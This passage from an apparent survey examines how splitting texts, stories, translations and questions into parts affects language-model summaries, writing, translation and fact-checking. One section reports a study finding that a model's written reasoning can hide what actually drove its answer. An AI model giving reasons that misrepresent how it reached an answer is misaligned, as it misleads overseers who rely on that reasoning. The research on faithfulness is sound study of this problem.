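Adding well-chosen passages to the summaries helped a little, but replacing the summaries with passages made the results much worse, especially for novels. Original passages take up far more room per event, and the resulting summaries focused on casual dialogue and scene description. The ranking was reversed on measures that compare a summary directly with the book, where a summary of trivial scenes can score well even if it misses the plot. On one of these measures, using cited passages alone scored 78.4 for novels, while ordinary merging scored 57.8.

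To find out which measure to trust, Ou and Lapata checked the claims in several summaries of one novel by hand. With ordinary merging, 59.1% of the claims were correct. Adding extracted sentences raised this to 72.7%, and using the sentences alone lowered it to 48.8%. The first two percentages are consistent with as few as 22 claims per summary, in which case the improvement is three claims. The results also give little evidence that merging itself adds errors, since 60.0% of the claims were correct when the model read the text in a single pass.

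Giving the merging steps passages from the book can correct an invented detail, but it is less likely to restore an omitted one. The search for passages about chapter 2 would start from a summary that doesn't mention the barometer, so it would probably miss the passage about its purchase. Later steps choose only from passages that earlier steps kept.

### Dependency and conflict between chunks

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LLM×MapReduce*, distinguish two problems that an aggregator faces when workers read chunks separately. *Inter-chunk dependency* is their term for a cross-boundary dependency. *Inter-chunk conflict* means that different chunks contain contradictory evidence, and the aggregator has to resolve the contradiction before it can answer.

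They handle dependency with a fuller interface, in which each worker returns the relevant facts, its reasoning, a provisional answer and a confidence score out of five. If a worker finds nothing relevant, it reports this and the later steps ignore its output. This saves space, but in Ana's story it would leave out Luis if the worker with the opening chunk failed to identify him as relevant.

The confidence scores are used to resolve conflicts. They are useful only if all workers apply the same scale, so the prompt includes an example about Jerry, who is 18, can swim and wants to be an athlete. The claim that Jerry can swim gets 5 points, the claim that he will become an athlete gets 3.5, and the claim that he can play chess gets 0.

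Zhou, Li and colleagues tested the system on inputs that averaged over 100,000 tokens, using Llama 3 70B with a window of 8,000 tokens. Its average score on English reading tasks was 41.2. Removing the example that sets the scale lowered the score to 39.2, and removing the four-part record as well lowered it to 25.9, so most of the benefit came from the record.

The system made little difference to summaries by a model that could already read long texts. Qwen2 72B scored 31.9 without dividing the text and 32.4 with the system. Its score rose much more, from 23.0 to 46.5, when the task was to name a masked character in a script. Dividing did not help with this task in Xu and colleagues' tests, so a fuller interface may recover some of what is lost at the boundaries. However, Llama 3 70B scored only 17.5 on the task with the same interface.

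An aggregator that only chooses among the workers' answers is particularly bad for summaries. LongAgent, an earlier system, groups similar answers and picks one from each group at random. With Llama 3 70B, it scored 2.2 on summaries, compared with 30.6 for LLM×MapReduce, probably because each worker's answer covers only a small part of the book.

Confidence scores can't resolve every conflict. The worker that read about a request for the heroine's hand might be quite sure of the proposal. In a story, two chunks can disagree because something has changed. If the key is under the flowerpot on Friday and gone on Sunday, both workers would be right to give 5 points, so the aggregator needs to know which chunk comes first. A year later, *ToM* (2025) still described the separate processing of chunks as the major challenge for such systems, and proposed organising the document as a tree to keep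 related parts connected.

### Reading the whole book at once

Many books no longer need to be divided. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) describes giving GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 whole books in single prompts, the longest close to 600,000 tokens. It is less clear that this produces better summaries.

With models from 2024, dividing the text usually brought summaries closer to a reference summary, as in Xu and colleagues' tests. Ou and Lapata also found this for novels, where merging scored 42.2 and a single pass scored 35.2. But they truncated texts to fit the model's window of 128,000 tokens, and their novels averaged 133,000 tokens, so the single pass often missed part of the book. *NexusSum* (2025) also reports that a system of several agents working through film scripts in chunks got better results than single prompts to long-context models. It too measures similarity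 to a reference summary, which doesn't directly test whether the summary's claims are true.

Newer models cover long books much better in a single pass. Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, had nine models summarise 150 novels and matched each sentence of the summaries to the chapters it describes. GPT 5.4 left out 17% of chapters, while the human-written plot summaries on Wikipedia left out 22%. Gemini 3.1 Pro left out 24%, and the weakest small model 45%. The models' averages include prompts that gave only the title and author, so they understate how well the models cover a book when given its text. GPT 5.4's summaries were also slightly longer than the human ones, which gave it room to cover more chapters.

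Most of the models focused on the endings more than people did, especially when they had the full text. Claude 2 had the same tendency with its 88,000-token chunks. Wu and colleagues noticed that their divided system favoured earlier material instead. Merging might counteract the bias towards endings, because every part of the book gets its own summary, but Hicke and colleagues did not test divided summaries.

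Long context windows haven't eliminated errors either. *Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested 12 leading models on legal cases that often exceeded 100,000 tokens. The models left out important information more often than they invented information, and their summaries got worse as the cases got longer. *LongNovel* (2026) treats invented content in summaries of long novels as an unsolved problem and offers a test for detecting it. Its reference summaries were produced by a careful form of merging. For the Chinese novels, people summarised units of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens, and Gemini 3 Pro then condensed the joined summaries, making a second attempt if the first strayed too far from them.

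In the closest recent comparison on a strong long-context model, *SPD-RAG* (Akay, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) used 102 questions, each about a set of reports or papers totalling 200,000 to 250,000 tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.0 out of 100 when it read everything, and 58.1 when separate agents each searched one document and it combined their findings. The divided system cost 38% as much. Its agents ran on a cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and saw only the passages their searches returned, so the boundaries between documents may explain only part of the difference in scores.

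If coverage matters most and the book fits in a strong current model's context window, summarising it in a single pass is probably better than merging summaries of its parts. Merging has scored higher on similarity to reference summaries, but those results come from older models. No published study appears to have had a leading 2026 model summarise the same new books both ways and then checked the summaries' claims against the text.

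Merging does make checking easier. Wu and colleagues point out that someone who doubts a statement in the final summary can trace it through the intermediate summaries to the original passage, and often find the step where it went wrong.

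## Dividing a long text in order to write or translate it

A worker who writes part of a book creates facts that later parts must respect. If chapter 2 gives the ferryman a glass eye, he must still have it in every later chapter. A mistake in a summary, by contrast, leaves the book unchanged, and anyone can go back to it. *Narrative World Model* (2026), a paper on memory for AI novelists, lists what models tend to lose track of while writing an otherwise appealing scene: who knows a secret, where an object is, whether a promise was fulfilled and how a relationship changed.

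Two workers writing chapters 2 and 3 at the same time could easily give the same ferryman different eye colors, so most systems write the chapters in order. Even then, the number of pairs of chapters that could conflict grows faster than the book, from 45 pairs in a book of 10 chapters to 780 in a book of 40.

### Outline, chapters and record

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The model writes an outline with a short description of each chapter.
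2. It writes the first chapter.
3. It updates a record of the characters and events.
4. It writes the next chapter from the outline and the record, often without the text of the earlier chapters.
5. It repeats the third and fourth steps to the end.

The model writes the outline before the chapters, so the record has to include the details that the chapters add. It can be a summary that the model rewrites after every chapter, or a list of separate entries. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) uses a list with three parts. The first gives each character's location, goal, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition. The second lists past events that the outline doesn't mention, and the third lists what the story has set up but not yet resolved, such as an unanswered question or a promised confrontation.

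Here is an invented example of a record that leaves something out.

> **Chapter 1.** Teresa had come to tune the hotel's piano. She had been deaf in her left ear since she was six, so she asked the manager to stand on her right while he explained the job.
>
> **Record.** Teresa is a piano tuner staying at the hotel. The manager hired her and seems nervous.
>
> **Chapter 2.** At dinner the cook bent to Teresa's left ear and whispered that the manager had sold the good piano in March. She thanked him and went on eating.

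Everything in the record is true, and chapter 2 reads well on its own, but the plot now depends on Teresa hearing with her deaf ear. Like the purchase of the barometer in the detective novel, her deafness seemed too minor to record. An entry for each character's physical condition would probably have preserved this detail. The outline might also have helped if it had included the cook's whisper to Teresa, and if the worker had looked for details that affect whispering.

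### Contradictions in stories written in one go

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models contradict themselves. Its test, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Some prompts give only a premise, while others supply an opening, a plot, or both the beginning and the end. The contradictions fall into five categories: timeline and plot, characters, the rules and geography of the story's world, factual details such as names and numbers, and narrative style.

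To find them, another model scans the story for each category and picks out passages that might conflict. It then compares them in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. For every contradiction it has to quote both passages, give their positions and explain the conflict, so a person can check the verdict quickly. In one story it paired a sentence about Dorian's "blue eyes" with a later one in which he and his twin have "matching emerald eyes".

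The checker found only 550 of the 1,000 errors that the researchers planted in 200 stories, so the true error rates are probably well above the reported ones. It still did better than two professional web novelists, who read the same stories and found fewer than a fifth of the errors.

GPT-5 had 0.113 errors per 10,000 words, or about one in every eleven stories. Two systems that write in several steps had more, with 0.674 for SuperWriter and 1.033 for DOME. These figures don't show that dividing the work caused the extra errors, because Li, Guo and colleagues don't name the models on which the two systems ran, and models writing alone ranged from 0.113 to more than 3. *Generating Long-form Story Using Dynamic Hierarchical Outlining with Memory-Enhancement* (2024) reports that DOME's rate of conflicts was 15.2% lower than that of Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, a much older and weaker model than GPT-5.

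Most of the systems in the test wrote each story in one go, so a boundary can't explain their contradictions. The number of errors grew roughly in line with length, although the correlation was much weaker for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.48) than for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (0.97). Li, Guo and colleagues report that contradictions cluster near the middle of the story. For six of the seven types whose positions they list, the original fact came 20% to 24% of the way through on average, and the contradiction 34% to 49%. Errors spread evenly through the story would also have an average position near the middle, so it is less certain that errors cluster there than that they increase with length. When a model contradicted a fact, it usually still had that fact in its context.

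### The same model with and without chapters

A fair test has to use the same model with and without dividing the text. Wan and Chen did this with 100 ConStory-Bench prompts and a target of 10,000 words. The table gives contradictions per 10,000 words. The figures for DOME come from only 20 prompts.

| How the model wrote the story | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| In one go | 9.3 | 8.0 |
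| In chapters, with a summary rewritten after each | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| In chapters, with a list of entries | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| StoryWriter (several agents and a compressed history) | 11.8 | 7.7 |
| DOME (a database of facts and relations) | 16.8 | 11.4 |

These rates are far higher than those in *Lost in Stories* because Wan and Chen used a different judge and counted every contradiction it reported, often counting the same one under several types. The rates are therefore useful mainly for comparisons within the table.

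With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, stories written in chapters with a summary had about as many contradictions as stories written in one go, and with GPT-5.6 Luna they had somewhat fewer. The boundaries may still have caused some contradictions that this comparison doesn't show, because only the chapter versions worked from a detailed plan. Length was another reason to divide, since only 21% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's first attempts at a whole story came within 20% of the target length, compared with 74% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

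DOME did worse than the undivided model in both columns, but not in every comparison. In *ConWriter*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran it with three models at three lengths. It had fewer contradictions than the same model writing in one go in five of the nine comparisons, and more in the other four.

Wan and Chen then compared the summary with the list in stories of up to 100,000 words:

| Target length in words | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, list | GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | GPT-5.6 Luna, list |
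|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| 20,000 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 9.0 | 7.7 |
| 50,000 | 11.5 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 7.7 |
| 100,000 | 11.8 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 7.2 |

For these figures, the judge checked roughly the last 10,000 words of each story for contradictions with anything earlier, and the whole story for abandoned plot threads. In an earlier trial, it checked whole stories for contradictions and reported 3.7 per story at 20,000 words but only 9.3 at 100,000, presumably because it missed most of them. In a 10,000-word story, the last 10,000 words include the opening, which has nothing before it to contradict. This may explain part of the jump between the first two rows.

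With a summary, the rate was highest in the longest stories, but with a list it didn't rise beyond 50,000 words. At 100,000 words, the rate with a list was 39% lower than with a summary for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 23% lower for GPT-5.6 Luna. A story of that length by DeepSeek-V4-Flash cost about $1.32 with the list and $1.39 with the summary, though the list was cheaper only because of a discount for text that the model had already processed.

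*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) compares three ways of giving a model context from the earlier parts of a story. GPT-5 wrote 200 ConStory-Bench stories in five to eight parts each. It made 1.350 errors per 10,000 words when it received only the outline, a running summary and the previous passage, 0.200 when it received all the earlier text, and 0.185 when it received a structured record called NarraWorld. Human readers found the last two practically equal. The boundaries were in the same places each time, so the nearly sevenfold difference between the first two came entirely from what the model received.

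The simplest solution for a 9,000-word story is therefore to keep all of it in the context. A record may be better for longer stories. In a test with 14-chapter stories of at least 40,000 words, NarraWorld scored 90 out of 100 for overall quality and keeping the full text in the context scored 85, although the full text did better on the coherence of the story's world. The test used only five story openings, with three runs of each.

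### How records go wrong

Wan and Chen looked at individual stories to see where the summaries failed. In one, a Dr Vale says that she was born in 1961. A later version of the summary has "approximately 1963", and near the end of the story she gives her date of birth as 6 February 1963. The summary ran to more than 4,000 words, so it had room for the right year. But as with the running summaries of whole books, each rewrite could change a detail. In a list, the model can replace one entry and leave the others unchanged.

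A list can also preserve a mistake. In another story, Bishop Armitage orders an exorcism in the opening chapter, but by the fifth he is called Bishop Haldane. The model, GPT-5.6 Luna, entered the new name in the record, and the story never went back to Armitage. The model could have searched the earlier chapters and corrected the text, but it rarely did so, averaging at most 0.2 corrections per story at any story length.

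Looking back at earlier chapters helps when the model does it, because a record can contain an event without the chapter's exact wording. In 20,000-word stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the full system had 8.4 contradictions per 10,000 words. The rate was 9.4 without the record, even though the model reread and searched earlier chapters much more often. It was 9.8 when the model had the record but couldn't read, search or correct earlier chapters, and 10.9 when it had only the summary.

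Fiction also needs a record of what each character believes. In an example from *Shared Worlds, Private Minds*, Leo leaves a key in a drawer, and Mara moves it into a hollow book while he is away. If the record has only the key's current location, the writer of the next chapter may send Leo straight to the book. The writer has to preserve Leo's outdated belief until he finds out, whereas in a software project someone should correct an outdated assumption. Removing the characters' beliefs from NarraWorld lowered its quality score for the 14-chapter stories from 90 to 86.

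Another approach is to check each new scene before it enters the record. Li, Yang and colleagues' system, ConWriter, first lists what must be true before the scene, what must change during it and what must not happen. It then checks the draft against these conditions and rewrites only the sentences that break them. In eight of nine comparisons, its texts had fewer contradictions than those the same model wrote in one go, and in the ninth neither had any.

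However, each comparison covers only 20 stories. For GPT-5.4-nano at 12,000 words, the reported rates amount to one contradiction with ConWriter and two without it. The tests of ConWriter's separate parts are no more convincing. Removing the record of events raised the error rate from 0.13 to 0.75, and removing the checks raised it to 0.68, but the 0.13 corresponds to a single contradiction, and the reduced versions wrote about twice as much text. The result for DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 12,000 words is somewhat more convincing, with about eight contradictions with ConWriter and 16 without it.

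### Translating in pieces

A translator works from a fixed source text, as a summariser does, but also makes choices that later pieces have to be consistent with, as a writer does.

Pronouns can be mistranslated when even neighbouring sentences are separated. The Spanish sentence *Llegó tarde* can mean that he, she or it arrived late, and a worker who receives it without the surrounding text has to guess which. Similarly, "It was rusty" becomes *Er war rostig* in German if "it" is a key, which is masculine, and *Sie war rostig* if it is a door, which is feminine.

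Names and terms can be inconsistent between distant parts of a text. One worker may write Tchaikovsky and another Chaikovsky. If one worker translates "the Contractor" in the lift contract as *Auftragnehmer* and another as *Unternehmer*, each clause is good German, but a reader could reasonably wonder whether the contract has a third party.

Forms of address combine both problems. English has one "you", while German has the formal *Sie* and the informal *du*. Two colleagues in a novel might say *Sie* until they become friends in chapter 9 and *du* from then on. The worker translating chapter 10 needs to know about this switch, which the English "you" doesn't show.

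These dependencies need different remedies. Larger pieces, or a few preceding sentences, should make most pronouns clear, because the noun is usually close by. They help little with a term that recurs every thirty pages, so workers also need a shared glossary. But a glossary can mislead a careless worker if, for example, it translates "bank" as *Bank*, the word for a financial institution, and the text means a riverbank. Forms of address need something closer to a story record, with an entry for each pair of characters that notes when they switch from one form to another.

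### How large a piece to translate

In *DocHPLT* (2025), researchers trained models to translate one, two, five or ten sentences at a time, or whole documents. On their own test set, quality rose steadily up to ten sentences, but models trained on whole documents did worse than those trained on ten-sentence pieces. They found no clear trend on a second test set, WMT24++, and think differences in document length may be the reason.

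The best chunk size seems to depend on the model's training data. *Multilingual Contextualization of Large Language Models for Document-Level Machine Translation* (2025) reports that models trained on documents beat sentence-level models, especially when the chunks were large, while TowerInstruct-Mistral-7B and EuroLLM-9B-Instruct got worse as the chunks grew. *Doc2FRC* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points to a mismatch between the lengths of the pieces in training and in use, and therefore cuts documents into chunks within a fixed range of lengths. For models with 7 billion parameters, training on these chunks worked substantially better than training on whole documents. Models that translated a whole document directly tended to repeat phrases, and their translations got worse as the text went on.

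Those are small models, but larger ones have trouble with length too. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026), a study of literary translation, cites work from 2025 showing that even strong commercial models leave out a significant amount of content when they translate very long documents. A reader who doesn't know the original may never notice, because the text on either side of the gap can still read smoothly. Smaller pieces make such gaps easier to find. If each worker translates one paragraph, a program can at least check that every paragraph has come back and that none is suspiciously short.

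Researchers have only recently begun to measure this in whole books. *Extending Automatic Machine Translation Evaluation to Book-Length Documents* (2025) notes that in most evaluations, models still translate one sentence or segment at a time. Its method splits a book and its translation into sentences, matches them automatically and scores the matched pairs. In the paper's experiments, the method worked about as well as ordinary sentence-level scoring, even when the translation skipped or added text.

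Text length also affects a model used as the judge. In *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025), commercial models found significantly fewer errors when they assessed a whole document at once than when they assessed it in segments. A translation made in one go could therefore look better than a divided one only because the judge read it whole, so a fair comparison has to give the judge pieces of the same size for both. But a judge that sees one segment at a time can't detect that two friends have gone back to *Sie* three pages later, because each page is correct German. To find that error, someone has to collect every exchange between the two from the whole book and compare them.

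## Dividing a question or an argument

A question can be divided even when there is no long text to cut up. Suppose someone asks whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore. One worker answers that The Shins formed in 1996, another answers that Paramore formed in 2004, and the aggregator compares the years and replies yes. The example comes from a study by Anthropic researchers, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. Their procedure has three stages:

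1. A model lists subquestions. One may refer to the answer to another, as in "In which year did the singer named in answer 1 die?"
2. Separate model calls answer the subquestions that are ready, each without sight of the original question or the other subquestions. The model puts their answers into the remaining subquestions and repeats this stage until it has what it needs.
3. A last call answers the original question from the collected subquestions and answers.

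Researchers in factored cognition, the study of reasoning in small separate steps, wanted to divide questions and arguments mainly so that people could check each part. A patient can't judge a surgeon's whole case for an operation but may be able to check that the scan report contains the measurement the surgeon relies on. If people could check every step of an argument this way, they could supervise experts or AI systems that know far more than they do.

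Dividing a question or an argument works only if the parts together settle the whole. *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation* (2026), a paper about checking database queries, makes this a strict requirement. The proposed system looks for a division that meets the requirement and that the checker is most likely to judge correctly, with a deduction for each extra judgment. The requirement is easier to state for queries than for arguments in ordinary English because a query has an exact meaning.

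### Judging film reviews one step at a time

Ought tried the idea on ordinary arguments in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then supported the claim with a *claim tree* of subclaims and quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations that undermined the argument.

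Each tree had three versions. At depth 0, the judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with up to 200 characters of quotations for it and 200 against. At depth 2, some judges saw the claim with its subclaims and had to assume that the subclaims were true, while others saw a single subclaim with its quotations. The judges never saw the review, and they saw each step without the rest of the tree.

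At least four people estimated the probability that each step was valid, and Ought combined their estimates by taking a percentile. For example, the 25th percentile of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% is 17.5%. A claim passed only if the combined estimate was above a chosen threshold at every step.

Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. The results for depths 0 and 1 also include two trees that had too few judgments at depth 2.

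| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps per tree | 1 | 1 | 4.2 |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51. Evidence clearly helped the judges, but it's doubtful that the second level did, because judges gave 33 correct verdicts out of 51 without it and 34 out of 49 with it. Judges who weighed subclaims could also read up to 600 characters, compared with 400 at depth 1.

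Ought chose the percentile and threshold for each depth after seeing the data. The aim was to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, above 80%. Other settings gave worse results at depth 2:

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Share of true claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
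| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The 1st percentile of a handful of estimates is practically the lowest one, so under the best setting any judge could veto a claim with an estimate well below 23%. This probably helped because the judges were too trusting. Their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, even where the expert had written a false claim.

### What a short quotation can't carry

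To find out why the method failed, Ought looked at individual trees using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. With these settings, the method accepted nine false claims and rejected 12 true ones.

One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The expert supported it with two quotations from the review, "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". Anyone who sees only these quotations will probably think of teenagers. The reviewer meant immature adults, which is clear from the rest of the review, where, for example, one of them is described as a college graduate.

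Ought describes the pattern with probabilities. If *S* is the false claim, *q* the quotation and *t* the full text,

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

The claim is likely given the quotation alone, but very unlikely given the full text. The second expert had only 200 characters to show this. Sometimes about 300 would have been enough, but in other cases the evidence was scattered across a review of about 5,000 characters. A judge who accepts the claim in such a case may have weighed the evidence provided correctly.

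Judges also overlooked missing evidence, which contributed to eight of the nine false acceptances. In one tree, the claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite China's ban on the film. The subclaims were that the review emphasised the film's politics and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread. Neither subclaim gave the reason for the excitement, which was the film's artistic view of history rather than its politics. The second expert couldn't point out that evidence was missing, because rebuttals had to be quotations and a quotation can't show that something is absent.

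Indirect evidence also caused trouble for true claims. One review praises a film by describing how a decent woman suffers one small humiliation after another. The paragraph as a whole is favourable, but no single sentence gives much evidence of the film's quality. Ambiguous or indirect evidence played a part in six of the 12 wrong rejections. The experts' mistakes in writing claims or choosing evidence played a part in eight, so dividing the argument does not explain all the wrong rejections.

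### Reading tests and relays

An earlier progress update from Ought describes two less formal trials. In the first, groups of seven to ten people answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admission test, by writing subquestions for one another. Most sessions allowed 90 seconds per piece. A group needed at least one to two hours for a question that takes one person five to ten minutes. The sessions lasted only an hour, so the groups finished few questions, though Ought thought they could have solved many or all of the questions with more time. Ought concluded that a limit on the number of characters passed between pieces would work better than a time limit, which made people frantic.

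In the second trial, people took turns at mathematical programming puzzles, each working for ten minutes and leaving notes for the next. The 98 people who signed up made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles and solved four. This isn't strong evidence against dividing, because 15 of the puzzles had fewer than five attempts, or less than 50 minutes of work. Some participants also couldn't have solved the puzzles alone, and nobody worked on them undivided for comparison. Participants did better once they stopped trying to make as much progress as possible themselves and spent some of their time restating the problem or writing tests for the next person.

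### Subquestions in separate contexts

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested whether dividing a question makes a model's written reasoning more *faithful*, meaning that it reflects how the model reaches its answer. A model can settle on an answer for one reason and give a different reason in writing. The researchers gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to a model closely related to Claude 1.3, which Anthropic released in 2023. They compared ordinary step-by-step reasoning with two ways of dividing a question, one that answered the subquestions in a single context and one that answered them in separate contexts.

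In one test of faithfulness, researchers inserted a mistake into a model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. If the final answer changed, the model was relying on what it had written. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer. The model never mentioned these suggestions in its reasoning, so a drop in accuracy showed that something missing from the reasoning had influenced the answer.

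| | Step-by-step reasoning | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Using separate contexts lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with ordinary reasoning. That removed most of the benefit of reasoning, since the model scored 79.7% with worked examples and no reasoning. But a wrong suggestion did less than half as much damage, because a worker that is asked only when Paramore formed isn't shown what the user believes. In a third test, where the correct answer in every worked example was "A", the three methods differed little.

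Most of the effect of inserted mistakes came from using subquestions, and separating the contexts added only 4.9 points. This sensitivity is also a disadvantage, because if the model relies on every subanswer, a wrong one is more likely to make the final answer wrong. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also found that some subquestions had unresolved references and made no sense without the original question, and that the model sometimes repeated an unanswerable subquestion.

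The comparison can't show how much the missing context reduced accuracy, because the methods also differ in the number of model calls. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects by having open models solve mathematics problems in a fixed series of calls, with the original problem either shown to or hidden from every call after the first. In the most extreme case, Google's gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% of problems when later calls saw only the previous call's output and 55.5% when they also saw the problem. A single undivided call solved 79.5%. Hiding the problem therefore caused most of the loss, but dividing the work still lowered accuracy by 24 points when every call saw the problem.

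Adding text was not enough to produce the gain. On a second set of problems, Bu and colleagues blanked out nearly all the words of the problem but kept its layout, and accuracy didn't improve. The information the first call passed on mattered more. Suppose Tom has 11 marbles, three more than twice as many as Mia, and the problem asks how many Mia has. If the first call is told to list the quantities and the question, it might return "11 marbles, 3, find Mia's marbles". The next call could easily subtract and answer 8, when the right answer is 4. In a three-call version, asking gemma-3-12B to include every relationship between the quantities reduced the loss from 36.5 points to 7.0.

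Newer models have the problem too, since gemma-4-12B lost 37.0 points. But the main tests were all in mathematics, and no model had more than 24 billion parameters. On the only other task the researchers could measure cleanly, the loss was smaller in all four comparisons, though these covered only two models. The loss may also be smaller for the strongest models.

### Checking facts one claim at a time

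Automatic fact-checkers split a long answer into single claims, search for evidence on each, and have a model judge each one separately. FActScore, a widely used measure, is the share of claims that the evidence supports. Checking small claims makes it possible to locate an error exactly, but each claim loses the context of the sentences around it.

Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DnDScore*, give the example of "He was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema", which yields "He was a director", a claim that is true of many men. They scored one set of computer-written biographies in several ways. On average, the evidence supported 33.0% of the bare claims. The figure rose to 46.0% when a model first added names and other details to the claims, and to 61.5% in one version that also showed the checker some context. The highest score isn't necessarily the most accurate,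 but a measure that can nearly double without any change to the biographies is hard to interpret.

Sometimes the missing context can't be recovered. To check "They will update the policy next year", a checker needs to know who "they" are, which policy is meant and when the sentence was written. Claimify, a system described in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), looks for the answers in the user's question and the neighbouring sentences. If readers would probably still disagree about the meaning, it discards the sentence. Similarly, a careful worker would report that the lease's "Notice Period" has no definition.

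To measure how much missing context matters, Metropolitansky and Larson have a model write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible. They then search for evidence on both versions and compare the verdicts. In their example, John Smith supports government regulations in a podcast about electric cars. The short claim "John Smith supports government regulations" might be judged false because he opposes regulations in health care, although the original sentence was right.

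They tested Claimify and three other methods on answers from Microsoft's Copilot. The two verdicts differed for 11.5% to 13.5% of claims, depending on the method and search engine. Claimify had the lowest rate with both search engines, by a small margin. Some of the differences may have arisen because the searches found different pages, rather than because the claim had lost information.

For another 7% to 10% of claims, both versions passed, but the evidence for the short one didn't support the full one. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a sentence that calls Miller "the architect" of an immigration policy. The short claim "Miller has been described as an architect" would pass if the search found a Miller who designs buildings.

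Adding all the available context to a claim can also cause errors. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) discuss the claim that Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. The claim should say that she is a Swedish footballer, to distinguish her from others with the same name. If it also gives her date of birth and her club, a checker may reject it because the evidence doesn't mention those details. Gunjal and Durrett therefore recommend *molecular facts*, which add just enough to identify the subject and prefer details that many documents are likely to contain.

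They tested this on 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched a human's and didn't rest on evidence about the wrong person.

| Method | Correct overall | Correct on unsupported claims | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare claims | 68.7% | 22.4% | 7.6 |
| Simple instruction to add context | 76.2% | 33.6% | 15.6 |
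| SAFE, a more cautious instruction | 73.4% | 31.9% | 9.9 |
| Molecular facts | 74.7% | 38.8% | 15.0 |

All three ways of adding context helped, but with each one the checker still misjudged most of the unsupported claims. In a separate test, Gunjal and Durrett estimated that unnecessary additions could lead a checker to reject from 1.7% of claims with SAFE to 9.6% with the simple instruction. Wanner and colleagues suggest giving the checker both versions of a claim and asking it to judge only the short one, so that it can use the added details to understand the claim without having to verify them.

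### When splitting claims improves accuracy

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, describe the same trade-off as for chunks of a document. In their formula, splitting helps when

A(split) × (1 − E) > A(whole) × (1 − e).

Here A is the checker's accuracy on claims of a given complexity, E is the error that splitting and repeated searching introduce, and e is the error from a single search. Suppose E is 0.20 and e is 0.05. If a weak checker is right 65% of the time on whole texts and 85% on small claims, splitting raises its overall accuracy from 62% to 68%. If a strong checker is right 88% of the time on whole texts and 92% on small claims, splitting lowers its overall accuracy from 84% to 74%.

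To test this, they joined one to nine sentences from chatbot answers and had GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of claims. The scores are F1, where 1 is perfect.

| Sentences in the text | Not split | 3 claims | 6 claims | 9 claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Splitting a single sentence only made results worse, while longer texts were checked best when split into a moderate number of claims. The effect also depended on the checker's strength. On short claims from Wikipedia, splitting raised a weak checker's accuracy from 54.8% to at most 56.9%, but lowered a stronger one's from 80.0% to between 71.1% and 76.8%. In an earlier test, *MiniCheck* (2024) reported almost no change in accuracy for GPT-4, although splitting multiplied the cost by two to four. If this pattern continues, splitting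 will improve the accuracy of today's much stronger models even less, though it still shows where an error is.

Poor splits explain part of the loss. Hu and colleagues found that splits omitted context, left claims ambiguous, broke simple facts into repetitive fragments or changed the meaning. On one set of longer answers, a method that aims for very small claims lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 57.9%. When a model first corrected these errors, accuracy rose to 67.0%. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) also found that checkers don't do best on the smallest possible claims.

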